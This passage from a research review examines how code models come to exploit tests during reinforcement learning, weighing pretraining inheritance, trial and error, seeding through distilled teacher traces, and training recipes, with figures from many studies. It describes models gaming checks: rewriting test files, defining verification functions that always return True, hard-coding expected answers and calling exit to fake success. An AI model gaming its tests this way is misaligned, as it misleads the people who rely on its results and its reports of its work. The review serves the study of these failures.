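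A code model builds the line from a few tokens. Assume it starts a line with `os` once in a thousand times, continues with `._` once in a hundred, then writes `exit` 80% of the time and `(0)` half the time. These values are invented, but they allow for the line being very out of place in a function about lists. The probability is then

$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$$

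or one in 250,000. With 512 rollouts per step, as in the DeepSeek-R1 run, and one opportunity per rollout, the line would appear about once every 490 steps. The model is roughly 23 quadrillion times as likely as the typist to write it.

Nearly all the remaining improbability lies in the first two tokens. Once a model has written `os._`, the rest is likely to follow. A model that predicts ordinary code better has less probability left for lines that do not belong, so it may start stray exit calls less often. If it does start one, it is more likely to finish it correctly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the perplexity of OpenAI's base models on unseen code from the company's own codebase. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*,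 an analysis for the evaluator METR, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. An average over ordinary code does not show whether this improvement makes a given exploit more or less likely overall.

A language model may also overlook exploits that a blind search would find. The Q*bert bug required a sequence of hops with no apparent purpose, and Sims's swimming creatures gained speed by twitching small body parts quickly enough to build up errors in the physics simulator. Nobody would plan either exploit before seeing it work. Lehman and colleagues similarly argue that a language model offers little help in searching for kinds of program far from its training data, while random edits can in principle reach any program.

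Repeated sampling does not necessarily widen the search. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a language model that repeatedly modified programs could end up alternating between two states. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary random sampling with a method that uses the model's internal representations to find varied responses. The second method did better for most combinations of model and task, so random sampling had been missing answers the model could produce. It probably misses some exploits too.

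### Words from pretraining, the exploit from chance

In the strongest modern form of the trial-and-error view, a language model starts out knowing more than the random typist because it has learned to code in pretraining, but it still finds the exploit by chance. From ordinary code, it learns that an exit call ends a process, that a class can define its own rule for equality, and that a configuration file can change how a test runner reports its results. These features all have legitimate uses, and the view doesn't require any pretraining document to show how to fool tests with them. During reinforcement learning, the model happens to put one in an unusual place and the tests pass. If every other rollout in the group failed, this one receives the largest advantage the formula allows.

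GenProg worked in much the same way, combining human-written statements into arrangements that no human had chosen. A language model can draw on far more code and is far better at predicting which pieces fit together, so it should need many fewer attempts.

An exploit that was too rare to find at the start of training may also become reachable through intermediate steps, if each step raises the reward. Under X-Coder's partial credit, a program that hard-codes the answer to one test gets a slightly higher reward than a program that fails every test, and hard-coding a second answer raises the reward again. A full lookup table can develop this way, much as the boat's circling could develop from hitting a single extra target. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model has to produce a complete exploit before any of it is rewarded.

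If exploits are found by trial and error, many of the first ones should look like accidents, and some that never appear in the starting model's samples should turn up late in training. Removing documents about reward hacking from the pretraining data should make little difference, because the remaining code would still contain all the parts needed to build an exploit. Repeated runs from one model should differ in which exploit they find as well as when they find it. The inheritance view predicts more agreement between runs, at least for exploits that the starting model already produces at a measurable rate.

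### Does the language already contain the exploit?

Defenders of inheritance can reply that this division of labour overstates the role of chance. In the example of the exit call, the typist and the model both relied on chance, and the factor of 23 quadrillion between them came entirely from what the model had learned. The parts also contain more of the exploits than they seem to. Programmers invented and wrote down the convention that an exit code of 0 means success. Python's standard testing library includes an object, `mock.ANY`, that compares equal to everything, so that a test can ignore values that don't matter. A model that has learned what this object does has already learned most of the equality exploit.

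Some experimental evidence also suggests that trial and error often fails when a model rarely produces the rewarded behavior at the start. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models only for producing one particular string. Some of the models had first been fine-tuned to make the string more or less likely. Models that almost never produced the string at the start failed to learn it. One that produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without progress, while another, at about 0.5%, never did. These last two models also differed in size and family, so the figures do not establish how high the starting rate must be for a model to learn the string.

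An exploit is also easier to find than a single target string. Long and Rinard found that many different incorrect programs can pass a weak test suite, and the model needs to sample only one of them. If a thousand distinct exploits each have a probability of one in a million, the chance that a rollout contains one of them is about one in a thousand. An audit of the starting model that searched for one known exploit would probably miss this danger, because each exploit is so rare on its own.

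*Countdown-Code* reports a result that could support either side. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the hacking rate of the model Qwen3-8B rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL on the arithmetic puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as RL actively triggering the behaviour, but the model already hacked occasionally before RL, and its fine-tuning data contained hacks.

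Both sides can agree that the model already knew the parts of the exploit and that sampling determined when it first combined them. They disagree about whether the model had already learned to associate those parts with passing a test. Experimenters could check this before any RL by giving the starting model matched prompts for easy and very hard problems, with and without visible tests. If exit calls are accidents, they should appear at about the same low rate in every condition. If they appear mostly when the tests are visible and the problem is too hard to solve, the model has already learned what such a call can achieve.

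## The view that exploits are seeded by fine-tuning on another model's solutions

Many developers fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. Those solutions can contain the exploits that, on the trial-and-error view, a model finds by chance, such as an exit call or a rewritten test. On the seeding view, the stronger model, or teacher, wrote the first exploit that appears in a run, the developers kept it because it passed the tests, and the student learned to reproduce it.

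### From teacher to student

The route has four steps:

1. The teacher attempts a large set of programming tasks, often several times each.
2. The developers run the tests and keep only the attempts that pass, a practice called test-filtered rejection sampling.
3. The student learns to imitate the kept attempts token by token.
4. RL trains the student further, often against tests of the same kind.

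The datasets can be too large for anyone to read in full. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned coding agents on 300,000 traces from a single teacher model, each recording the reasoning, commands and edits in one attempt.

The tests filter out the teacher's failed attempts but keep its working exploits, which pass by definition. As in the filter formula for RL, the kept traces have the same ratio of exploits to honest solutions as the teacher's original attempts. The student then learns from every kept trace, even one it would never have sampled itself in RL.

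### How many exploits survive the filter

Let $h$ be the share of attempts in which the teacher solves the task honestly, and $e$ the share in which it exploits the tests. The share of exploits in the kept data is

$$c = \frac{e}{h + e}$$

The same teacher can therefore produce nearly clean data on one set of tasks and badly contaminated data on another:

| Tasks | Honest | Exploit | Failing | Exploits among kept traces |
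|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% | 1% | 39% | 1.6% |
| Hard | 2% | 1% | 97% | 33% |
| Hard, and the teacher exploits more when stuck | 2% | 5% | 93% | 71% |

The share of exploits in the data also depends on how developers choose among passing attempts. Suppose half the tasks are moderate and half are hard, as in the first two rows, and the teacher makes 16 attempts at each. If the developers keep every pass, exploits make up 3.1% of the data. If they keep one random pass per task, the share rises to 10.5%. Under the second rule, nearly every moderate task contributes one trace and so do 39% of the hard tasks, and a third of the traces from those hard tasks are exploits. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report on an agent model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also describes keeping one attempt per task, the highest-scoring one, in part of its training data.

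Figures from the developers of the Qwen models give a rough idea of what a test filter would keep in practice. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), they ran an automated review of one model's attempts at its own training tasks, about 60% of which passed. The last column below combines their frequencies and pass rates:

| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate | Share of passing attempts |
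|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | 2.9% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5.2% |

Attempts with tampering passed less often than average, so keeping only attempts that pass the tests would reduce their share somewhat, but most of it would remain. Retrieved solutions would become more common. These figures are upper bounds on exploits, since an attempt can edit a test file and still contain a genuine fix. The model was not serving as a teacher, but a developer who distilled from it and filtered only by tests would get roughly this mix of data.

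### Countdown-Code with and without a teacher

Khalifa and colleagues tested the whole route on their arithmetic puzzle, which has separate proxy and true rewards. The prompt shows the puzzle file and the test file in full, asks for edited versions of both, and states that the model earns a reward only if the test passes. A model can therefore exploit the test by changing just a few words in a file it must write out anyway.

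The teacher was OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which produced about 16,000 traces. When it could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the verification function or made it return True, although nobody had asked it to cheat. The researchers kept all 15,599 traces with a proxy reward of 1, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were exploits. The teacher passed on nearly every attempt, so the filter hardly raised that share. The arithmetic above predicts a higher share of exploits on tasks the teacher fails more often.

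They first applied RL directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two learned to exploit the test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, while the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to exploit on the teacher's traces for five epochs (passes through the data) and repeated the RL:

| Model | RL alone | RL after fine-tuning on the teacher's traces |
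|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no exploiting | 80–90% of rollouts at peak |
| Qwen3-8B | no exploiting | 80–90% at peak, with a slower rise |
| Qwen3-4B | no exploiting | under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | no exploiting | under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | no exploiting | no sustained exploiting |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no exploiting | near zero |

All six students started the second round of RL with exploit rates close to zero, so checking a few of their solutions beforehand would have revealed little. But each RL step sampled 256 attempts, eight for each of 32 puzzles. A student that had copied the teacher's exploit rate of 1.2% would produce about three exploits in the first step, so discovery would be almost immediate.

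Fine-tuning also taught the students the answer format and a good deal about solving the puzzle, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the exploits. To isolate it, the researchers removed every exploit from the fine-tuning data, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and ran the same RL. Exploiting stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward settled at about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. For this model and this puzzle, whether exploits took over during RL depended on about 190 exploits among the 15,599 fine-tuning traces.

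### The number of exploits and their share

The first dataset had little effect on smaller models, perhaps because exploits were too rare in it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore built sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, replacing honest traces with exploits to vary the share. They trained three small models on each set.

All three models began exploiting earlier when contamination was higher. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached an exploit rate of about 80% at every contamination level, so the level affected only how soon it got there. At the lowest level, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached 45–52% at the two higher levels.

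Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of exploits causes the difference. Their design rules out dataset size as an explanation by fixing the total at 2,000 traces, but the number of exploits then rises with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, so the design cannot separate the two. A comparison with the larger dataset suggests that the share matters more. About 190 exploits among 15,599 traces left Llama-3.2-3B below 20%, whereas 100 among 2,000 took it to 80%. But the smaller set also contained only 1,900 honest solutions, compared with about 15,400 in the larger one, so the student may have turned to exploits because it had learned less about solving the puzzle.

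The results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that distillation from a contaminated teacher can suppress one exploit while teaching another. With RL alone, this model exploited the test in about 60% of its attempts. After fine-tuning on data that was 5% exploits, it levelled off at 19%. The other 95% of the data may have made honest solutions easier to reach, or steered the model away from the exploit it would otherwise have found.

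### The copied exploit

The best evidence for copying is the form of the exploits. In the final evaluation, nearly every exploit from the seeded Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test file, as its teacher had. Every exploit from Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained by RL alone, changed the target in the puzzle file, and none changed the test file. About 7% of the 3B model's exploits also changed the numbers the model had to use. The difference between the two models appeared at both sampling temperatures tested.

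Both models attempted a puzzle where the goal is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The seeded model tried a few combinations, wrote that it could override the test suite, and defined a verification function that always returns True. Its reasoning was in short titled paragraphs, a format typical of OpenAI's reasoning summaries. The unseeded model reached 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and set the target to 175.

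The model with a teacher used the teacher's method, whereas both models should have drifted towards the easiest exploit if exploits came only from the reward. Chance is unlikely to explain this, and inheritance from pretraining could explain it only if the two models started with different habits, which is possible because they differ in size as well as in training. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3B model but trained only a small set of added weights in the 7B model (LoRA). A cleaner test would compare exploits from Qwen2.5-3B with and without a teacher, since that model learned to exploit either way.

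The students may also have learned a general tendency to exploit rather than a single technique. Khalifa and colleagues infer this from testing three seeded models on HumanEval after training them on the puzzle. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of exploits rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after RL, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These exploits copied expected answers from the visible tests, which the teacher had not demonstrated. But Khalifa and colleagues identified exploits using a language model instructed to look for copied values and hard-coded answers, so the dominance of hard-coding partly reflects those instructions.

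### Models that do not fit

The two models that learned to exploit without the teacher's traces show that seeding is not necessary. Khalifa and colleagues had not fine-tuned these models, but the models' developers may have used solutions from other models during instruction tuning. This defence of the seeding view is weak unless someone finds the exploit in those data. The puzzle also made the exploit easy to find, since every response had to restate the target and a model only had to write a different number. Trial and error could plausibly find that in a few thousand rollouts. A teacher's example should matter more for an exploit that requires several coordinated edits, which trial and error would have more trouble finding.

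Llama-3.1-8B shows that seeding is not sufficient either. Like Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, it was fine-tuned with LoRA on the same traces, but its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout RL. This resistance does not extend to the whole Llama family, since the smaller Llama-3.2-3B exploited heavily once contamination reached 5%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training explain the resistance. The 8B model may also have needed more contamination, or repeated runs might have produced exploits. Whatever the reason, something in the student determines whether a copied exploit becomes common during RL, which gives the inheritance view a role even when a teacher supplied the exploit.

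### Honest answers with exploit-minded reasoning

Removing every exploit from the data worked in Countdown-Code, but it may fail if the honest solutions come from a teacher that was thinking about exploits. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment that deliberately created this situation. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They used a system prompt to instruct it to pass the tests even if that meant treating particular inputs as special cases, and it did so in 28% of its responses.

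The researchers then built a training set with no exploits. They drew ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to screen out any remaining exploits. They then checked the results by hand and found two or three exploits the model had missed. The final set contained 146 examples. For training, the researchers removed the system prompt, so the data seemed to show a model responding to an ordinary request.

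The trained model exploited the tests more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, exploiting fell. The answers in the training data were honest in both cases, so the increase must have come from the rest of the response combined with the missing prompt. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and recognised that one test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect expectations but then wrote the correct function.

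One explanation is that the training prompt no longer accounts for this reasoning, so the model learns to produce it by default. Countdown-Code (Khalifa et al.) reports a converse case that fits the same explanation. The prompt described the loophole during RL, and the models exploited it in nearly every attempt. Exploiting almost disappeared when the description was removed at test time. Here the prompt accounted for the exploits, and the models learned to produce them only when the prompt described the loophole.

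GPT-4o-mini may also have picked up traits from patterns in its own outputs that are unrelated to their meaning. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Exploiting rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had exploited often from the start. But every model exploited more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so the effect does not depend entirely on the teacher and student being the same model. Training on the answers without the reasoning would be a more direct test, and several commenters on the post asked for it.

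The experiment included no RL, and the researchers are almost certain that this mechanism is not why frontier models exploit tests today. The mechanism is relevant to distillation because developers also give teacher models instructions that may be missing from the student's training prompts. If a teacher is told to make the tests pass, training on its traces could make a student more likely to exploit tests, even when those traces end in honest solutions.

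Something similar may occur outside code. *OPD Before RL* (2026) studied science questions graded by a language model against a rubric, a list of requirements for a good answer. One student model first imitated teacher responses written to satisfy the rubric. During RL, its responses increasingly included claims to have met the requirements without the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for a student that had trained on its own responses with guidance from a teacher. When the grader stopped giving credit for claims alone, the first student's score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's barely changed. The students were prepared by different methods, not just on different text, so this only suggests that the imitated text was the cause.

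Data would be hardest to clean if they contained no sign of the behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess environment that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They made a teacher model cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The teacher then wrote 100,000 sequences of numbers, and student models trained only on those sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of ordinary teachers, or of teachers altered with random vectors, did so in at most 7.3%.

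Searching the number sequences for exploits would have found nothing. But the teacher and the students shared a base model, and the students learned the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the text. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass a different skill, counting letters, to a student from another model family, nothing transferred. This may be one reason cleaning worked in Countdown-Code, where an OpenAI model taught students from other families and rarely exploited the tests.

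### Cleaning in practice

Developers already remove some of this material, often to stop a teacher from looking up the answer. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that their teacher sometimes searched a project's version history for the official fix. They deleted the part of the history that contained it, and the share of valid traces fell only from 31% to 30% in a test on 100 tasks. They also discarded low-quality traces that had passed, including some that modified the tests, which reduced the set from 14,600 traces to 14,100. The student's success rate on a benchmark of real software issues rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. If most of the discarded traces were exploits, about 3% of the passing data was contaminated, more than twice the share in Countdown-Code.

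Students trained on the cleaned data still benefited from leaked answers. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 57.6% of the issues on older versions of the benchmark, which could still contain the official fixes in their history, and 52.6% once the fixes were removed. It may have inherited the tendency to search the history from its base model, or learned it from the teacher. Deleting the fixes does not prevent a teacher from searching for them, and a student can imitate a search that found nothing. Tao and colleagues did not follow fine-tuning with RL, so they did not test whether cleaning delays the first exploit during RL.

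Ludwig and colleagues discarded every trace in which the teacher edited a file that the official test changes also touched. This rule removes traces that rewrite those tests, but not traces that use a lookup table. In the larger of their two training stages, the teacher could not run the project's code, so the team selected traces without running tests. That avoids favouring exploits that pass the tests, but it also keeps more wrong solutions.

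Before collecting traces, *Sage-A1.5* submitted an empty patch to each task and flagged any task where the patch earned a reward. It hid the reference solution and the final tests while the teacher worked, blocked the teacher's network access, and audited the traces for signs that the teacher had obtained the solution anyway. These checks mainly target leaked answers, but a teacher that receives no leaked information can still write a program that recognises the visible tests.

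Even perfect cleaning would not explain how the teacher came to exploit tests. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with RL, so o4-mini may have found its exploit by trial and error against a faulty test, or RL may have amplified a habit from pretraining. o4-mini may also have learned the exploit from another model's solutions or from documents that describe it. Seeding can explain why a student exploits its tests within the first hundred steps, but the first model in the chain of teachers must have produced the exploit without copying another model.

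## The view that the training recipe matters more than the starting rate

On the recipe view, whether and when an exploit takes over depends mostly on how developers set up the training run, and little on whether the exploit was inherited, found by trial and error, or seeded. The recipe includes the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and any penalties. Changing these can make an exploit take over earlier or later, even with the same starting model and therefore the same starting rate of exploits.

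### The starting rate in 325 runs

The main evidence on code comes from *SimHack*, in which Deng and colleagues carried out 325 RL runs on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The runs covered 33 recipes and 19.3 million rollouts, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the loophole was that the model could define the `run_tests()` function itself. In the other 20, the prompt showed example tests and asked for the most minimalist code that would pass them, so the model could hard-code the answers. In both environments, a successful exploit earned the same reward as a correct solution.

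Deng and colleagues sampled the starting models on every problem, so they could compare each model's initial exploit rate with its time to onset. They found that a model with a higher initial rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. But the models also differed in size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting rate.

A comparison within the hard-coding environment avoids that problem. Among the responses that passed only the example tests, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding eventually dominated training, so a developer who ranked the two behaviours by their starting rates would have worried about the wrong one.

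The exploit rate partway through training may mislead too. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes how models trained on a flawed reward learn, before exploits become visible, to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the reward will accept it. A model with a low exploit rate could therefore have already learned much of what it needs to exploit the reward.

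Even runs with the same model and recipe reached onset at different times. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times under each of eight recipes, then used five runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five. The predictions were off by 24% on average. The largest error, 45%, was for the recipe that began with the problems on which the starting model exploited least. The runs shared a starting rate, so random sampling produced much of the variation in onset.

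The error was exactly zero for one recipe, probably because none of its runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues record such runs as reaching onset at the last step, which would make all their values identical. This recipe used a learning rate less than half the usual one. If its runs never reached onset, the lower learning rate was enough to keep exploits below half of the rollouts for the entire run.

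### More rollouts and easy tasks first

Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 can bring onset forward. Deng and colleagues explain this by discovery, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit. The advantage formula adds a second reason. Suppose one rollout in a thousand is an exploit and every honest attempt fails. In a group of $G$ rollouts, a lone exploit gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and the update averages over the group, so the exploit's push on the weights is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Larger groups therefore weaken the push from each lone exploit but contain exploits more often. With 16 prompts per step, as in these runs, the two effects combine as follows:

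| Rollouts per prompt | Chance that a step contains an exploit | Push from one lone exploit | Average push per step, compared with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23% | 0.24 | 1 |
| 32 | 40% | 0.17 | about 1.4 |
| 64 | 64% | 0.12 | about 2 |

More rollouts should therefore speed up an exploit's growth as well as its discovery. However, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt also raised the number of samples per step from 256 to 1,024. Deng and colleagues measured onset in steps, so the run with 64 rollouts had drawn four times as many samples by any given step. It is unclear whether larger groups would make onset earlier if the total number of samples stayed the same.

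The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems, as developers often do, led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems come last. Correct solutions are rare on those problems, so few are rewarded alongside an exploit. The filter result also suggests that exploits can come to dominate on tasks the model cannot solve honestly.

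*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Here too, the exploit rate rose with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. The experiment involved no training, so it supports only the first part of the explanation, that models exploit more when a task is hard.

Deng and colleagues then designed problem orders by hand and selected four that their simulator predicted would delay exploits. In real training, exploit onset came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four ordinary orders: random, easy first, most-exploited first and most-exploited last. Accuracy before onset was also slightly higher. All eight orders used the same problems and the same starting model, so the starting rate cannot explain the difference in onset.

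Changing the penalty can have an even larger effect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that a KL penalty applied to the prompt kept exploit rates under 3% on three tasks, while standard training with the same reward and environment reached rates as high as 100%.

### Predicting onset before training

For each prompt, the SimHack simulator tracks only the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else, without modeling the network's weights. At each step, it draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities on every prompt according to which rollouts earned a reward. Deng and colleagues fitted these adjustments to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under a single recipe, then predicted onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight other recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average,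 compared with 24% for predictions from five real runs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the predictions from real runs.

These figures slightly understate the errors because they include the recipe with zero error. Without it, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs, so the simulator still does much better. But the simulator needs the starting rate on every prompt as an input, so its success shows that the starting rate is useful in combination with the recipe.

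The fitted simulator also estimates how much an exploit on one prompt encourages exploits on others. By these estimates, a few prompts have an unusually strong influence and can cause exploits to start spreading. A sample response to the most influential prompt checks for three particular inputs, returns a stored answer for each, and returns 0 for everything else. Deng and colleagues report no training run without the most influential prompts, so the evidence that these prompts lead to exploits on others comes from the simulator.

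### How one prompt changes the answers to another

An exploit can spread between prompts because training on each prompt updates the same weights. The filter result leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues measured this effect exactly, using the same small multiplication task they had used to confirm the filter result.

The model had 101,706 parameters and answered each of 64 problems with a two-digit string from 00 to 99. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. For example, 17 is not the correct answer to any of the problems, but the verifier might accept it for some.

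When the model answers 17, the update makes that answer more likely if the verifier accepts it and less likely if the verifier rejects it. The update also affects other problems if the model uses the same weights to produce 17 there. If the verifier accepts 17 on most problems, the increases tend to outweigh the decreases, and the model gives the wrong answer on more problems. If the verifier accepts it on only one, decreases from up to 63 other problems work against the increase from that one.

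The exact formula for this drift, when training follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps, is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y'}\big[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $r(x',y')$ is the reward for answer $y'$ on prompt $x'$. The kernel $K$ measures how much making $y'$ more likely on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on prompt $x$. The covariance is positive if the answers on $x'$ that make $y$ more likely on $x$ tend to be the ones that earn a reward. If every prompt had its own weights, $K$ would be zero between different prompts and only the term for $x$ would remain.

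A simpler version considers only how one wrong answer $h$ on other prompts affects the same answer on prompt $x$. Let $K_{xx'}$ be the strength of that effect, and suppose every prompt has the same pass rate $V$. Measured against the average reward, $h$ has an advantage of $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where it does not. Let $u_{\text{eff}}$ be the share of the model's total probability of $h$, weighted by $K_{xx'}$, that falls on accepting prompts. The average advantage is then $u_{\text{eff}}(1-V) - (1-u_{\text{eff}})V$, which simplifies to $u_{\text{eff}} - V$, and the drift is

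$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(h\mid x) \approx \frac{W_x}{N}\,\big(u_{\text{eff}} - V\big), \qquad W_x = \sum_{x'} K_{xx'}\,\pi(h\mid x')$$

If the model gives $h$ equally often on every prompt and all the effects are equally strong, $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the fraction of prompts that accept $h$. With 48 accepting prompts out of 64, the last factor is $0.75 - 0.5 = +0.25$ at a pass rate of 50%, so the wrong answer becomes more common. At a pass rate of 90%, the factor is $-0.15$, so the wrong answer becomes rarer. With only one accepting prompt, the factor is negative at both pass rates.

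This formula partly supports the recipe view. Raising the starting rate of $h$ by the same factor on every prompt increases $W_x$, which changes how fast the answer grows or shrinks but not the direction. However, the direction does depend on which prompts the starting model gives $h$ on, so inheritance still matters. Li and colleagues found that the effects the formula leaves out are about as large as the one it describes, and that the formula predicted the direction of the full cross-prompt effect for 70% of the prompts they checked.

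### Wrong answers that work once or everywhere

To test the effect of sharing, Li and colleagues varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per prompt in every condition, so its false-positive rate stayed constant. They measured the hack fraction, the share of rewarded responses that are wrong, averaged over prompts. If training were a pure filter, this would stay at its starting value. The averages over ten runs were:

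| | Hack fraction | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer accepted on each prompt | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, the same wrong answer accepted on all 64 prompts | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The second row shows clear suppression, but the ten runs behind the 16.0% in the third row don't clearly show amplification. They ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting value. Amplification was much clearer at three times the learning rate, where the hack fraction for the answer accepted on every prompt rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average, while wrong answers accepted on a single prompt still became rarer. Group relative policy optimisation, with eight sampled answers per group, gave a similar contrast, with a rise of 66 points for the answer accepted on every prompt and a fall of 10 points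 for those accepted on a single prompt.

Raising the learning rate can also reverse the suppression. At ten times the original learning rate, even the wrong answers accepted on a single prompt became more common in all ten runs. But at every learning rate where training was stable, the hack fraction ended higher when more prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

Li and colleagues confirmed that shared weights were responsible by training a separate copy of the starting model on each prompt for the same number of steps. With shared weights, the hack fraction rose by an average of 2.1 points each time the number of prompts accepting the same answer doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the copies' hack fraction fell by 9 points and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

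The separate copies still departed from the filter result, which predicts no change. Without a penalty, gradient ascent favours whichever rewarded answer is already more common. For two rewarded answers to the same prompt, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the odds change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

If a model solves a task honestly 30% of the time and exploits it 0.3% of the time, this drift lowers the odds of the exploit. If the exploit starts out more common than the honest solution, the drift raises them. The effect therefore depends on the exploit's starting rate relative to the rate of honest solutions on the same task. Adding a strong KL penalty brought the hack fraction back to its starting value, as expected from the filter result. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, the penalty lowered accuracy from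 97.8% to 82.1%, because it also removed the helpful suppression.

A further experiment showed that the outcome depends heavily on which prompts the starting model gets wrong. Li and colleagues trained models to give the same wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, then varied only which prompts accepted it. Sharing weights now suppressed the answer even when half of the prompts accepted it, because the other half penalised it. This penalty was weaker in the main experiment, where the models had learned to give each wrong answer mostly on the prompts that accepted it.

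### Why an error rate is not enough

Other research also finds that the number of errors a verifier accepts is a poor guide to what training will do with them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for when exploits make up a growing share of accepted responses. They sort responses into exploits ($H$), correct answers ($G$) and rejected answers ($N$). For each group, a vector $s$ gives the change in the weights that most increases the group's probability. If $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are exploits, that share grows when

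$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term can be negative, but it is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with the current share of exploits. If the first term is −0.05 and the squared length in the second is 1, exploits lose ground while they make up less than 5% of accepted responses and gain ground above that. This threshold moves because the vectors change during training. A small difference in the starting share can decide whether exploits gain or lose ground if the share is near the threshold, but matters little otherwise.

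In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value. Another accepted them on only one side, so it had fewer false positives at the start. The one-sided verifier still gave worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. The researchers also rewarded particular phrases whether or not the answer was right. Initially rare phrases could spread if they usually came with correct answers, but faded if they usually came with wrong ones.

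Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each prompt. One repair removed a wrong answer that worked on all 64 prompts. The other removed 64 different wrong answers, each of which worked on a single prompt. Both repairs left the same number of errors, but accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

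### A possible reason why earlier studies disagree

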